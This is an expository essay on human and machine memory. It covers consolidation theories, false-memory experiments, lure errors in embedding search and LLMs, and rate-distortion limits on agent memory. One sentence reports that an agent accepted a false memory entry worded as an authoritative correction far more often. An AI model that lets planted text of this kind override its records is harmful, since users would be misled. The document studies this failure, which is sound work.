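They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When they repeated the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the older ones, the network took much longer to learn them, but its earlier knowledge was almost undamaged.

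Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had found a more severe failure in an earlier network. They trained it on a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive–dishtowel", and then on a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. The researchers called this catastrophic interference. People who learn both lists can still recall more than half of the first. Reducing the overlap between patterns reduces the interference, but the sparrow result depends on that overlap. With two stores, the brain can keep individual events separate in one and find what they have in common in the other.

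Replay also determines which parts of an event the neocortex learns. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who first heard Neil Armstrong's words from the moon on television at a grandfather's 70th birthday party. If later replays repeat the words in many different settings and leave out the party, the person will know what Armstrong said but not where they heard it. If the replays include the party, the neocortex can learn that too.

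### The same memory in a new place, or a new memory

According to the standard theory of systems consolidation, the neocortex ends up with essentially the memory that the hippocampus first held. Moscovitch and Gilboa, in *Systems consolidation, transformation and reorganization*, break the theory into eleven premises. These include the claims that memories of events and of facts go through the same process, that a memory of an event keeps its character after it moves to the neocortex, and that a consolidated memory stays stable. They judge that only two premises clearly hold up against the evidence, both about how the hippocampus binds and indexes the parts of a recent experience. But some defenders of the standard theory held a more flexible view. Larry Squire and colleagues wrote in 1984 that some elements of a memory disappear during consolidation while others join existing knowledge.

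Winocur and Moscovitch (2011), in *Memory Transformation and Systems Consolidation*, defend the main alternative, in which a memory needs the hippocampus for as long as it keeps its detail, and a different, more schematic version develops in the neocortex. The detailed version can survive alongside the schematic one, and the situation influences which one a person uses. A traveller might recall an argument at a ticket office in Lyon when a friend asks about that trip, but only a general idea of how refunds work when she books the next one. In fuzzy-trace theory, two versions also exist side by side, but both form during the event.

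If consolidation moves memories intact, the surviving old memories of patients like HM should be as detailed as anyone's, but if it transforms memories, these patients should retain mainly outlines and facts. Moscovitch and Gilboa add that the hippocampus helps people imagine scenes that never happened, and they find it hard to believe that it wouldn't also help people recall real scenes from long ago.

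### Why consolidating everything does harm

Neither account specifies which experiences the neocortex should learn from. Earlier network models assumed a fully predictable world, so more replay always improved both recall and generalisation. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, dropped that assumption and found that too much consolidation makes a learner worse at handling new situations.

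Their model has three parts. A "teacher" stands for the environment, a "notebook" for the hippocampus and a "student" for the neocortex. The teacher turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ using fixed weights $\bar{w}$ and some random noise $\varepsilon$, and the student tries to predict $y$ with weights $w$ of its own:

$$y = \bar{w}\cdot x + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{y} = w \cdot x$$

The notebook stores each of $P$ experiences after a single exposure and replays them, and the student adjusts its weights a little after each replay. Sun and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The first is the student's average error on the stored experiences, and the second is its expected error on any experience the teacher could produce:

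$$E_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(y_i - w\cdot x_i\right)^2, \qquad E_{\text{general}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(y - w\cdot x\right)^2\right]$$

In the main simulations, the student had 100 weights and the notebook held 100 experiences. Recall from the notebook was accurate from the start, but its predictions for new experiences were poor, because with 100 input values a new case is almost never close to a stored one. With a noiseless teacher, the student's memory error and general error both kept falling. With a noisy teacher, the memory error kept falling, but the general error fell at first and then rose because the student had begun to learn the noise in its 100 experiences as if it were part of the rule, which is called overfitting.

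A simplified case with one weight shows where the turning point comes from. Suppose that noise in the stored experiences makes them point to the weight $\bar{w}+\delta$, where $\delta$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. A student that starts at zero and has absorbed a fraction $f$ of what the notebook offers has the weight $f(\bar{w}+\delta)$. Its expected squared error is

$$E(f) = (1-f)^2\,\bar{w}^2 + f^2\sigma^2,$$

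where the first term is the pattern it hasn't yet learned and the second is the noise it has. The error is smallest at

$$f^* = \frac{\bar{w}^2}{\bar{w}^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\bar{w}=1$, a student that learns nothing has an error of 1. The other cases are as follows.

| Noise $\sigma^2$ | Best fraction to transfer | Error at that fraction | Error after full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
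| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

In the last row, full transfer is four times as bad as learning nothing. The full network could do worse than if it had learned nothing in the same way, and if the teacher was unpredictable enough, even a little transfer could be harmful. Overfitting was worst, and replay could help most, when the number of experiences equalled the number of weights.

Sun and colleagues propose consolidating memories only for as long as this improves generalisation. A learner can't observe its future errors, so it has to estimate them. One way is to leave some experiences out of the replay, test the student on them and stop when its predictions get worse. Another is to estimate the noise from the data, using the student's initial learning speed as a rough guide. Sun and colleagues doubt that the brain sets memories aside for testing and expect it to use cruder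 methods that sometimes fail.

Under this rule, an experience that the student doesn't absorb stays in the notebook. Sun and colleagues give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. She should generalise from the birds that swim and the strawberries that taste sweet. The match between the strawberries and her father's shirt is a coincidence, so it should stay part of her memory of that day. Whether a memory should be generalised depends on its predictability, not on its frequency, vividness or amount of detail. An arbitrary fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, still belongs in the general store if it is reliable. An experience can also be unpredictable because its pattern is too complex for the learner or depends on something the learner can't observe.

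The model could explain why hippocampal damage affects some old memories and spares others, since the unpredictable ones would never have left the hippocampus. But nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of an ordinary experience, or of the tasks in earlier studies of amnesia. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to those studies using assumptions that may be wrong. The mathematics of overfitting is well established, but the claim that the brain regulates consolidation this way still needs direct tests.

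### Fast learning that fits a schema

A schema is a framework of related knowledge that helps a person or animal learn something new. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, tested whether a schema speeds up consolidation in rats. They hid six flavours of food in an arena, each in a different place. At the start of each trial a rat tasted one flavour, and it could then find more in that flavour's place. The rats took about a month to learn the layout.

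The researchers then replaced two of the pairs with new ones and gave each rat one trial on each new pair. Two days later, they removed most of the hippocampus from ten of the 18 rats and performed a sham operation on the others. Both groups later remembered the new pairs. The rats with hippocampal damage could not learn any further pairs, so they had needed the hippocampus to learn the two new pairs but no longer needed it to remember them. In a second set of rats, removing it three hours after the trial erased the new memories, but removing it after 48 hours did not. Researchers had generally thought that rats needed weeks before they could recall a memory without the hippocampus.

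To test whether familiarity with the arena alone could explain the result, the group trained nine rats in two rooms. Each flavour kept its place in one room, while the pairings changed every two sessions in the other. The rats spent time in both rooms but learned new pairs in a single trial only in the consistent one, because they needed a stable pattern into which the new pairs could fit.

Critics suggested that the two days had only allowed connections within the neocortex to stabilise, and that no memory had moved there from the hippocampus. The group's reply, *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* (2008), rejects this explanation and proposes experiments to test it against their own. *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011) then reported that drugs aimed at one region of the rats' frontal neocortex could block the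 learning of new pairs. If the neocortex takes part from the start, it is not simply a slow learner. McClelland and McNaughton, two of the original theorists, have since revisited the question with Lampinen in *Integration of new information in memory*, and accept that information consistent with prior knowledge can sometimes enter the neocortex very quickly. This fits the penguin simulation, where the damage came from facts that contradicted the existing pattern.

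### Does sleep strengthen the gist?

Replay during sleep should strengthen whatever a set of memories has in common. In a word-list experiment, that could increase false memories of the theme word, which was not on the list. But sleep could also reduce these false memories by strengthening memory for the studied words.

Sleep increased false memory in some experiments and reduced it in others. In *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?*, Newbury and Monaghan (2018) combined 13 experiments with 596 participants in total. In one, people who had slept falsely recognised 73% of the words missing from the lists they had studied, compared with 57% for people who had stayed awake. In another, the figures were 74% after sleep and 86% after staying awake. Overall, sleep had no reliable effect on false memory, with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence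 interval −0.28 to 0.54).

List length explained part of the disagreement. All three experiments with ten-word lists found more false memories after sleep, and four of the five with 15-word lists found fewer. Newbury and Monaghan suggest that a long list already activates the missing word strongly, which leaves little for sleep to add. But three experiments are weak evidence for that conclusion, and Monaghan co-authored two of them. All five experiments with 15-word lists used recognition tests, so the type of test may also have contributed.

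In *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test, and a journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data. They gave 488 people 20 lists of eight words each. Two groups recalled the words about 12 hours later, one after a night's sleep and the other after a day awake. Two more groups recalled them immediately, one in the morning and the other in the evening, so that the researchers could check whether the time of day had an effect.

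The people who had slept recalled more of the studied words and produced fewer unrelated wrong words. They also wrongly recalled more of the missing theme words, but this difference appeared only when the researchers controlled statistically for the unrelated errors. At least with short lists, sleep seems to help people keep both the words and the theme. If it simply replaced wording with gist, they should have recalled fewer of the studied words.

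### Distortion through retelling

Retrieving a memory can strengthen it, but it can also introduce errors that the person later remembers as part of the event. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this in 1932 with "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English readers found strange. He asked the same people to write it down repeatedly over long periods. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* summarises the usual result as a shorter and more stereotyped story. Readers omitted much of what puzzled them and distorted the story by replacing unfamiliar things with familiar ones, such as a canoe with a boat.

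Bartlett reported examples with few statistics, and he didn't press his readers to be exact. When Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson stressed accuracy in the 1960s, people made far fewer errors, so some of Bartlett's readers were probably filling gaps knowingly to make a better story. Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated the experiment in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), with tests after 15 minutes, a week and six months. People recalled less over time, and their accounts became more distorted. Instructions therefore explain some, but not all, of the errors Bartlett found.

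Bartlett also used a method called serial reproduction, in which each person reads the previous person's version and writes it out for the next. Only the first person sees the original, so later people cannot restore a lost detail or recognise a mistake. A language model that repeatedly rewrites its own notes and discards the old ones has much the same problem.

Errors can similarly carry over from one recall to the next in a single person's memory. In *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion* (2012), Donna Bridge and Ken Paller taught people the positions of objects on a computer screen. The next day the participants tried to put some of the objects back in place, and on the third day they tried with all of them. They tended to place an object closer to where they had put it on the second day than to its original position. Even so, practice slowed forgetting, and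 they placed the objects they had practised more accurately than the others.

Putting a memory into words can also interfere with it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber. Those who did were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had listed American states and capitals. Many laboratories repeated the experiment together in a *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014). The effect was only 4 points when people described the robber straight after the video, but 16 points when they described him 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up.

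The effect is therefore real, usually smaller than the first report suggested, and sensitive to timing. Its cause is less clear. A description such as "thirties, short brown hair" fits many faces, and a witness who relies on it may lose the advantage of having seen the robber's face. But describing a face might also make witnesses more cautious about choosing anyone. Because the robber was in every line-up, we can't tell whether correct choices fell because memory got worse or because witnesses were more reluctant to choose.

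### Forgetting much and getting little wrong

Old memories can be mostly correct, although experiments like these can give the opposite impression. Nicholas Diamond, Michael Armson and Brian Levine tested this in *The Truth Is Out There* (2020). Younger and older adults took part in real events whose details the researchers could check, then described them freely after delays of days to years. They reported fewer details as time passed, and older people reported fewer than younger ones. But 93% to 95% of the details they reported were correct, regardless of age or delay. Memory researchers surveyed about this had expected far lower accuracy.

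Completeness and accuracy are separate measures, and a memory can lose one without losing the other:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{correct details reported}}{\text{details in the event}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct details reported}}{\text{all details reported}}$$

Suppose an event has 200 checkable details. Soon afterwards, a person reports 60 of them and gets 57 right. Two years later, she reports 20 and gets 19 right. Her completeness has fallen from 28.5% to 9.5%, almost entirely through omission, while her accuracy has stayed at 95%.

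The contrast with the laboratory results comes partly from the materials. The words on each of Roediger and McDermott's lists were all related to a word missing from the list, and Bartlett chose a story that his readers would struggle to follow. The tests also differed. People in Diamond and colleagues' study could leave out anything they were unsure of, whereas Bridge and Paller's participants had to place every object, even if they had forgotten where it belonged. Requiring an answer can turn an omission into a distortion, and the person may then remember that answer the next time.

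## Do AI memories make the same gist errors as people?

Software that compares texts by meaning can make gist errors much as people do, but large language models make almost none while they can read the original text. Researchers have tested both with DRM word lists, each of which leaves out a related word, such as "sleep", that psychologists call the lure.

### Word lists in vector search

Vector search ranks stored texts by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used this measure to build a recognition test. They embedded 24 word lists with a model called BGE-large and counted a test word as "remembered" if its similarity reached a threshold of 0.82. The system accepted 14 of the 24 lures, a rate of 0.58,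 compared with a human rate they give as about 0.55.

The 0.82 threshold was picked from a range of 0.50 to 0.95 because it rejected every unrelated word, not to match human results. The result depends heavily on that choice. In the four lists with published figures, lures scored between 0.819 and 0.835 and unrelated words averaged about 0.7. Studied words scored 1.000, presumably because each matched its own stored copy. A threshold of 0.81 would have accepted all four lures, and 0.84 would have rejected all four while still accepting every studied word. The human figure is also only a rough comparison, because it is typical of false recall. False recognition is closer to this test and is usually more common.

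The rate also varies between embedding models. In a follow-up, *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) compared each test word with the average embedding of its list. BGE-large again accepted 14 lures, at a threshold of 0.864, but the smaller MiniLM accepted only five (a rate of 0.21) at 0.82. The match with people's error rate therefore seems specific to one model at one setting.

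An agent's search usually returns stored texts rather than such verdicts, so it can't return "sleep" if nobody stored it. The practical equivalent of a lure is a real entry about something similar, such as the refund deadline for a hotel when the user asked about a train. The model reading the entry then has to detect the difference.

### Language models that can read the list

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put 12 word lists in the first message of a chat and then asked about 168 words, one per message. They repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt. For comparison, they cite a study in which people accepted 70% of the lures.

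| Model | Lures accepted | Other unseen words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2, 72B | 0% | 0% |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Within each family, the smaller model made more errors. But Qwen2-7B accepted unrelated words just as often as lures, so its errors were not gist errors. The newer Qwen2.5-7B made no errors when Ray Barman and colleagues showed it a list and asked whether the lure was in it, so a small model can do the task, at least when there is less to read. All these models are now old, and de Langis and colleagues left out models that reason before they answer.

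### Seven memory effects in GPT-4.1

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports a broader comparison covering seven memory effects, mainly in GPT-4.1. For four of the effects, the model read facts of the form "The person is in the location" and then judged both true facts and false ones that recombined the same people and places. The tests for the other three used word lists.

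| Effect | Usual result in people | Result in GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| List length | Recall worsens with longer lists; recognition hardly changes in well-controlled studies | Recognition worsened |
| List strength | Repeating one item doesn't harm recognition of the others | The same |
| Fan: how many facts share a person or place | More shared facts bring more errors | Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5% with two facts each instead of one |
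| Meaningful words | People remember them better than nonsense | Nonsense lowered accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.8% |
| Position in the list | People recall the first and last words best | Perfect recognition at every position |
| Lures | People accept many | Accepted 11.4%, against 5.3% of unstudied words overall |
| Generalisation | People extend what they learned to related cases | Measured by the same answers to lures |

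Cao and colleagues count five of these as matches, all except meaningful words and list position, but that count is generous. All their tests measure recognition, and their review of the human research implies that worse recognition of longer lists would be a difference from people. The generalisation result comes from the same answers as the lure result, so it isn't independent evidence. The lure effect is small, and two much smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted no lures. In one condition GPT-4.1 did some arithmetic before the test, but the list was still in its context window, so this wasn't equivalent to a delay in a human memory test.

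The fan effect is more worrying for agents. In a larger version, Cao and colleagues used invented names and linked each object or place to between one and 20 others. GPT-4.1 accepted at least 97% of the true pairs throughout, but the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 17% to 53%. The researchers also measured the model's evidence for each pair $q$ from the probabilities it gave to the answers "old" and "new":

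$$a(q) = \log \frac{P(\text{old} \mid q)}{P(\text{new} \mid q)}$$

The average rose from about −4.7 to 0, the point of indifference, for false pairs and from 6.6 to 8.3 for true pairs. The model still had the facts, but it had also begun to treat new combinations of familiar parts as familiar. Context length was part of the problem, since false acceptances also rose from 13% to 65% over the test as the context grew.

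If "Okafor" and "Turin" both appear often among the hundreds of bookings in a travel assistant's context window, the assistant could similarly report a trip to Turin that Okafor never took. The invented names had no meaning, so this is not a gist error. Global matching models of human memory explain it better.

### The geometric argument

*The Price of Meaning* turns the word-list result into a general claim: any memory organised by meaning must lose old items as it grows and must accept some things it never stored. The argument makes five assumptions:

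- The system scores an item $x$ for a query $q$ as $g(\langle w_q, \phi(x)\rangle)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the item's embedding, $w_q$ is a vector for the query and $g$ is an increasing function.
- Only meaning determines whether an item is relevant.
- The embeddings are the best possible within a limited budget of information.
- Around any item, meanings fill a space with a finite number of dimensions, so new items can always land close to old ones.
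- A lure lies within a distance $\delta$ of some weighted average of the studied items.

The result about forgetting treats new items as random arrivals. Let $\mu$ be the chance that an arrival lands close enough to an old item to compete with it, and let $\Lambda$ be the expected number of arrivals so far. The chance that the old item still has no competitor is

$$R = e^{-\mu\Lambda},$$

which approaches zero as the store grows without limit.

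For false recall, suppose that every studied item scores at least $m$ above the threshold $\tau$. The lure is almost an average of those items, so its score is almost an average of theirs. If $w_q$ has length 1, then

$$\text{score of the lure} \ge \tau + m - \delta,$$

and the system must accept the lure whenever $\delta$ is smaller than $m$.

The forgetting result follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't give a rate of forgetting. If one new item in a million competes with an old item, the old item has a 99% chance of having no competitors after 10,000 arrivals and a 37% chance after a million. If only one in a billion competes, the chance after a million arrivals is still 99.9%. Ray Barman and colleagues accept that their theorem proves that interference exists but doesn't show how large it is.

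The researchers' case that the effect is large in practice has a gap. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, BGE-large still found 99.8% of its targets after they added 40,000 sentences from the same articles. Retrieval fell to 81% only when they compressed its embeddings from 1,024 numbers to 64. They argue that real embedding models are still vulnerable because nearly all the variation in their embeddings lies in about 16 dimensions. But BGE-large and MiniLM both have 16 dimensions by that measure, and MiniLM found only 27% of its targets even before they added any of those sentences, so the measure can't explain the difference between the two models. BGE-large did forget substantially in *The Price of Meaning*, where the researchers added more noise to the queries and tuned a decay setting to reproduce their earlier forgetting curve. They also disclose financial interests in a company, Dynamis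 Labs.

The false-recall result is weaker than its summary, that no adjustment of the threshold can remove such errors. Raising $\tau$ reduces $m$, and once $m$ is below $\delta$, the theorem no longer guarantees that the system accepts the lure. The theorem would apply at every threshold only if $\delta$ were 0, which would require the lure to sit exactly on the average vector. That is impossible with most embedding models, because they scale their vectors to length 1, and an average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. The data also fit the theorem poorly. Ray Barman and colleagues report that $\delta$ was smaller than $m$ for all 24 lists, so the system should have accepted all 24 lures, but it accepted 14.

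A narrower theorem is on firmer ground. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions $d$ a system needs if some query must be able to return every possible set of $k$ items out of $n$, with a score gap of $2\gamma$ between the chosen items and the rest. They proved that

$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

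For a million items and $\gamma = 0.1$, this means at least 12 dimensions for every pair and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Real models need more than the minimum, but an agent that retrieves a few entries is probably far from this limit.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that geometry is seldom the obstacle. For each question in 20 datasets, they searched for a query vector that would retrieve the right documents from the existing embeddings. These vectors would find at least 95% of the right documents in nearly every dataset, while trained models' vectors rarely found more than half. The errors came mostly from how the models embedded the question. Better training might reduce these errors, but they also constructed a task on which a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps.

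### What exact matching and metadata change

*The Price of Meaning* describes two ways to get around its theorem: keeping an exact record of what happened, or separately checking what the search returns. Keyword search with BM25 accepted no lures and lost no items as competitors accumulated. It also agreed with vector search on only 15.5% of queries, which Ray Barman and colleagues treat as a loss of usefulness. But keyword search could still be correct where the two disagree. On a benchmark of simple questions about who has which attribute, Wikum and colleagues found that keyword search was nearly perfect, while a large embedding model trained on similar questions found 6.8% of the right documents. Keyword search still misses paraphrases that vector search can find, so each method makes up for some of the other's failures.

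Exact keys remove the confusion if the system can form the right key. In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) stored 16,309 Wikipedia facts under keys made from the subject and the relation, such as "Lyon" and "country". Lookup by key found every fact, while embedding search found 45.7%. However, when language models extracted facts from conversation, they named the same relation consistently only 40% to 70% of the time, and a lookup fails if the relation's name differs from the stored one.

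Exact matching doesn't help when old and new entries use the same words. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) added eight more entries to an AI travel agent's memory and tested whether it followed a user's updated preference. Before the additions, the agent succeeded 84% of the time.

| Eight added entries | Keyword search | Vector search |
|---|---|---|
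| Unrelated | 82% | 66% |
| Repeated history | 50% | 38% |
| Conflicting values for the same preference | 34% | 40% |

Growth alone mattered less. In a separate test, expanding the store from three entries to 135 lowered the average success rate from 51% to 46%, though not steadily. These stores are tiny, so the result doesn't show what happens with a million entries. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) proves that size hurts recall even without embeddings when a system must decide unprompted whether any memory is worth bringing up. At a given rate of false alarms, there is a limit to how often the system can pick the right memory, even if a language model reads every entry. The limit depends on how distinguishable the relevant record is, and no representation of a record can be more distinguishable than the record itself.

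Metadata such as dates, sources and a mark for replaced entries can distinguish texts that are equally similar to the question. The software has to supply this metadata, rather than take it from claims in the text. When Ding and colleagues worded a false entry as an authoritative correction, the agent's acceptance rate rose from 2% to 26% with keyword search.

### How far the comparison with people goes

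Fuzzy-trace theory's prediction that wording fades faster than meaning doesn't apply to stored text, because a file stays the same for years, while a person's verbatim trace weakens within minutes. Files are also easy to copy, and an agent can search its whole log for an exact phrase, which no person can do with their own past. The theory's claim that verbatim and gist traces form in parallel applies only if a developer builds the agent that way. The theory also predicts that children will sometimes make fewer gist errors than adults, but de Langis and colleagues found no comparable advantage for small models over large ones.

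An agent's model can't always use what the agent has stored, though. If the search misses a passage, or the passage doesn't fit in the context window, the model answers as if the record didn't exist. An old detail can become harder to find as similar entries accumulate, which looks like forgetting but is reversible. The model can also answer incorrectly even when it has the right passage. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), a system given the correct evidence correctly answered 89% of 56 questions about competing, similar facts, and one given the full history correctly answered 82%.

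The theory's account of how people avoid false memories applies better to AI. People reject a lure when they can recall the actual words, and large models reject nearly all lures when those words are in their context. The same 2026 study found that systems that kept raw or clearly attributed evidence resisted misinformation better than those that merged and rewrote it. The theory also predicts that an agent left with only a gist, such as "a list of words about sleep", will accept anything that fits it. The word-list experiments on language models don't test this, because the list was always in the models' context.

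## What is the best use of a limited memory, in theory?

In theory, an agent with limited memory should keep only the distinctions that would change what it does next. This follows from applying rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, to decisions. It assumes that the agent knows in advance which mistakes matter. An agent that writes its memory before it knows the question has to keep far more distinctions than one that writes it afterward.

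### The least loss for a given amount of storage

*Memory Is Communication* (2026) credits rate-distortion theory to a 1959 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The rate $R$ is the average number of bits stored per item. The distortion $D$ is the average loss from using the stored version in place of the original. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, define the lowest possible distortion at each rate, which in slightly different notation is

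$$D(R) = \inf_{f:\,R_f \le R}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[d(x,\hat{x}_f)\big].$$

Here $f$ is an encoding method, $R_f$ is its rate, $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}_f$ is what a reader can rebuild from the code, and $d$ is the loss from getting $\hat{x}_f$ instead of $x$.

Suppose an assistant has learned 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts about a user, with both answers equally likely, and has only 500 bits to store them. It could keep 500 facts and guess the rest, which would make about 25% of its answers wrong. The best possible code gets about 11% wrong, the solution of

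$$1 - h(D) = 0.5, \qquad h(D) = -D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D).$$

Such a code stores the label of a complete list that resembles the true one, so every fact becomes slightly unreliable.

That ranking depends on the loss function. An assistant that stores 500 facts exactly can identify which ones it lacks and say "I don't know" instead of guessing. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for admitting ignorance, keeping half the facts is slightly better than the 11% code, with an average loss of 0.10 per fact compared with 0.11.

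Nagy and colleagues point out that rate-distortion theory leaves each application to define loss, and that an efficient code first discards whatever is unimportant under that definition. In the sentence "Full refund until 6 pm on 14 March, then only half," if loss is measured in changed words, "6 pm" is two words out of eleven and no more valuable than any other two, but if loss is measured in money, the hour can matter a great deal and "only" doesn't matter at all. Whether something is a detail therefore depends on how loss is defined as well as on the text.

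The rate also depends on what the reader already knows. *Memory Is Communication* cites a 1976 result by Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv, which shows how information the receiver already has can reduce the number of bits needed. If the railway's website displays the refund terms for any booking, the assistant can look them up with the booking reference instead of storing them.

### Which histories can share a memory state?

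*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) defines loss for an agent as the harm that compression does to its decisions. The framework uses the following symbols:

- $h$ is a history, one possible version of everything that has happened so far.
- $q$ is a question or request, and $a$ is an action, such as an answer or a booking.
- $\mu_q(h,a)$ is the expected score, from 0 to 1, for taking action $a$ on request $q$ when the true history is $h$.
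- $\Delta_q(h,a) = \max_{a'}\mu_q(h,a') - \mu_q(h,a)$ is the loss from taking $a$ instead of the best action for that history.
- $K$ is the number of memory states. An encoder $g_q$ assigns each history to one state, and a rule $\pi_q$ picks one action for each state.

The best worst-case loss with $K$ states is

$$\epsilon^*(K;q) = \min_{g_q,\,\pi_q}\ \max_h\ \Delta_q\big(h,\ \pi_q(g_q(h))\big).$$

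The main theorem gives the exact condition under which an agent can forget the difference between histories. A set of histories $C$ can share one state with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ if and only if some single action $a$ has $\Delta_q(h,a)\le\epsilon$ for every $h$ in $C$. This is because an agent in a given state takes the same action whichever history is true, so that action has to be good enough for all of them. The theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it rules out the common practice of grouping memories by similar wording, since conversations that are worded almost identically can need separate states and conversations with nothing in common can share one.

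A group of histories may not fit together even if every pair in it does. Suppose three travellers can choose between trains, coaches and flights, and each refuses a different one. Any two of them could take the same kind of transport, but all three could not. Finding the best grouping is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper therefore uses a fast approximate method, and compares its results with the optimum on artificial problems with 20 situations, which are small enough to check exhaustively.

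| Memory states $K$ | Best worst-case loss | Loss with the fast method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.161 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The encoder in this framework reads the question and the entire history before it chooses a state. The limit $K$ therefore restricts how much information reaches the part of the agent that answers, not how much the agent can store. An ideal encoder could even work out the best action itself and use the state to name it, so a yes-or-no question never needs more than two states, however long the history. The framework thus describes a perfect search through a full log rather than a summary written in week 1, which has to serve questions that arrive in week 5.

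### A travel assistant with two memory states

A small invented example shows the difference. The traveller's ticket may or may not be refundable, and she may or may not have forbidden flights, which gives four possible histories. She will ask either "Can I get my money back?" or "Book my quickest way home." A wrong answer about the refund counts as a loss of 1, and so does booking a flight when she has forbidden them. Booking a train when she allows flights wastes half a day and counts as a loss of 0.4.

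| History | Refund: say yes | Refund: say no | Trip: book a train | Trip: book a flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$: refundable, never flies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_2$: refundable, will fly | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $h_3$: not refundable, never flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_4$: not refundable, will fly | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the assistant knows the question before it compresses, it needs only two states to achieve zero loss. For the refund question, it merges $h_1$ with $h_2$ and $h_3$ with $h_4$, and for the trip question, it merges $h_1$ with $h_3$ and $h_2$ with $h_4$.

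If the assistant must compress before it knows which question she will ask, no two-state memory works for both. Merging $h_1$ with $h_2$ is harmless if she asks about the refund. But if she asks for the trip, the assistant can't tell whether she flies, so its safest choice is a train, with a worst-case loss of 0.4. Grouping the histories by the flight rule instead would eliminate the loss on the trip but raise the worst-case loss on the refund to 1. The assistant needs all four states to avoid loss on both questions.

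The result also depends on whether the assistant minimises its worst loss or its average loss. Suppose only one traveller in ten forbids flights. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ merged, always booking a train has an average loss of $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, and always booking a flight has an average loss of $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. An assistant that minimises the average will book flights for everyone, including the travellers who forbid them. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* gives both versions of the loss and notes that a rare history can make the worst case very bad while hardly affecting the average. A developer who tunes a memory for average accuracy may therefore cause it to drop rare prohibitions.

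When the ticket office asks for the booking reference, QX7-41B, each possible code requires a different answer, so the assistant can't merge any two codes into one memory state. If each of the six characters can be any letter or digit, there are $36^6$ possible codes, about 2.2 billion. Storing one takes $\log_2 36^6 \approx 31$ bits, even if the assistant knows the question in advance. If it drops the last character, 36 codes remain possible and its best guess is wrong 35 times out of 36. The assistant can safely shorten a refund rule, because many wordings have the same practical meaning, but it must keep a random code in full unless it can always look it up elsewhere.

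### What it costs to store before the question is known

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, put a figure on the cost of compressing too early. They treat an agent's notes, a shortened prompt and a model's internal cache as cases of one problem, in which a history becomes a smaller memory $Z$ of at most $B$ bits. For a question $Q$ with correct answer $Y$, they derive a lower limit on the probability of error:

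$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y\mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

$H(Y\mid Q)$ is the entropy of the answer, the average number of bits needed to specify it once the question is known, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. The bound holds because the agent knows the history only through $Z$, so its reply can carry at most $B$ bits about the correct answer. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate from the remaining uncertainty.

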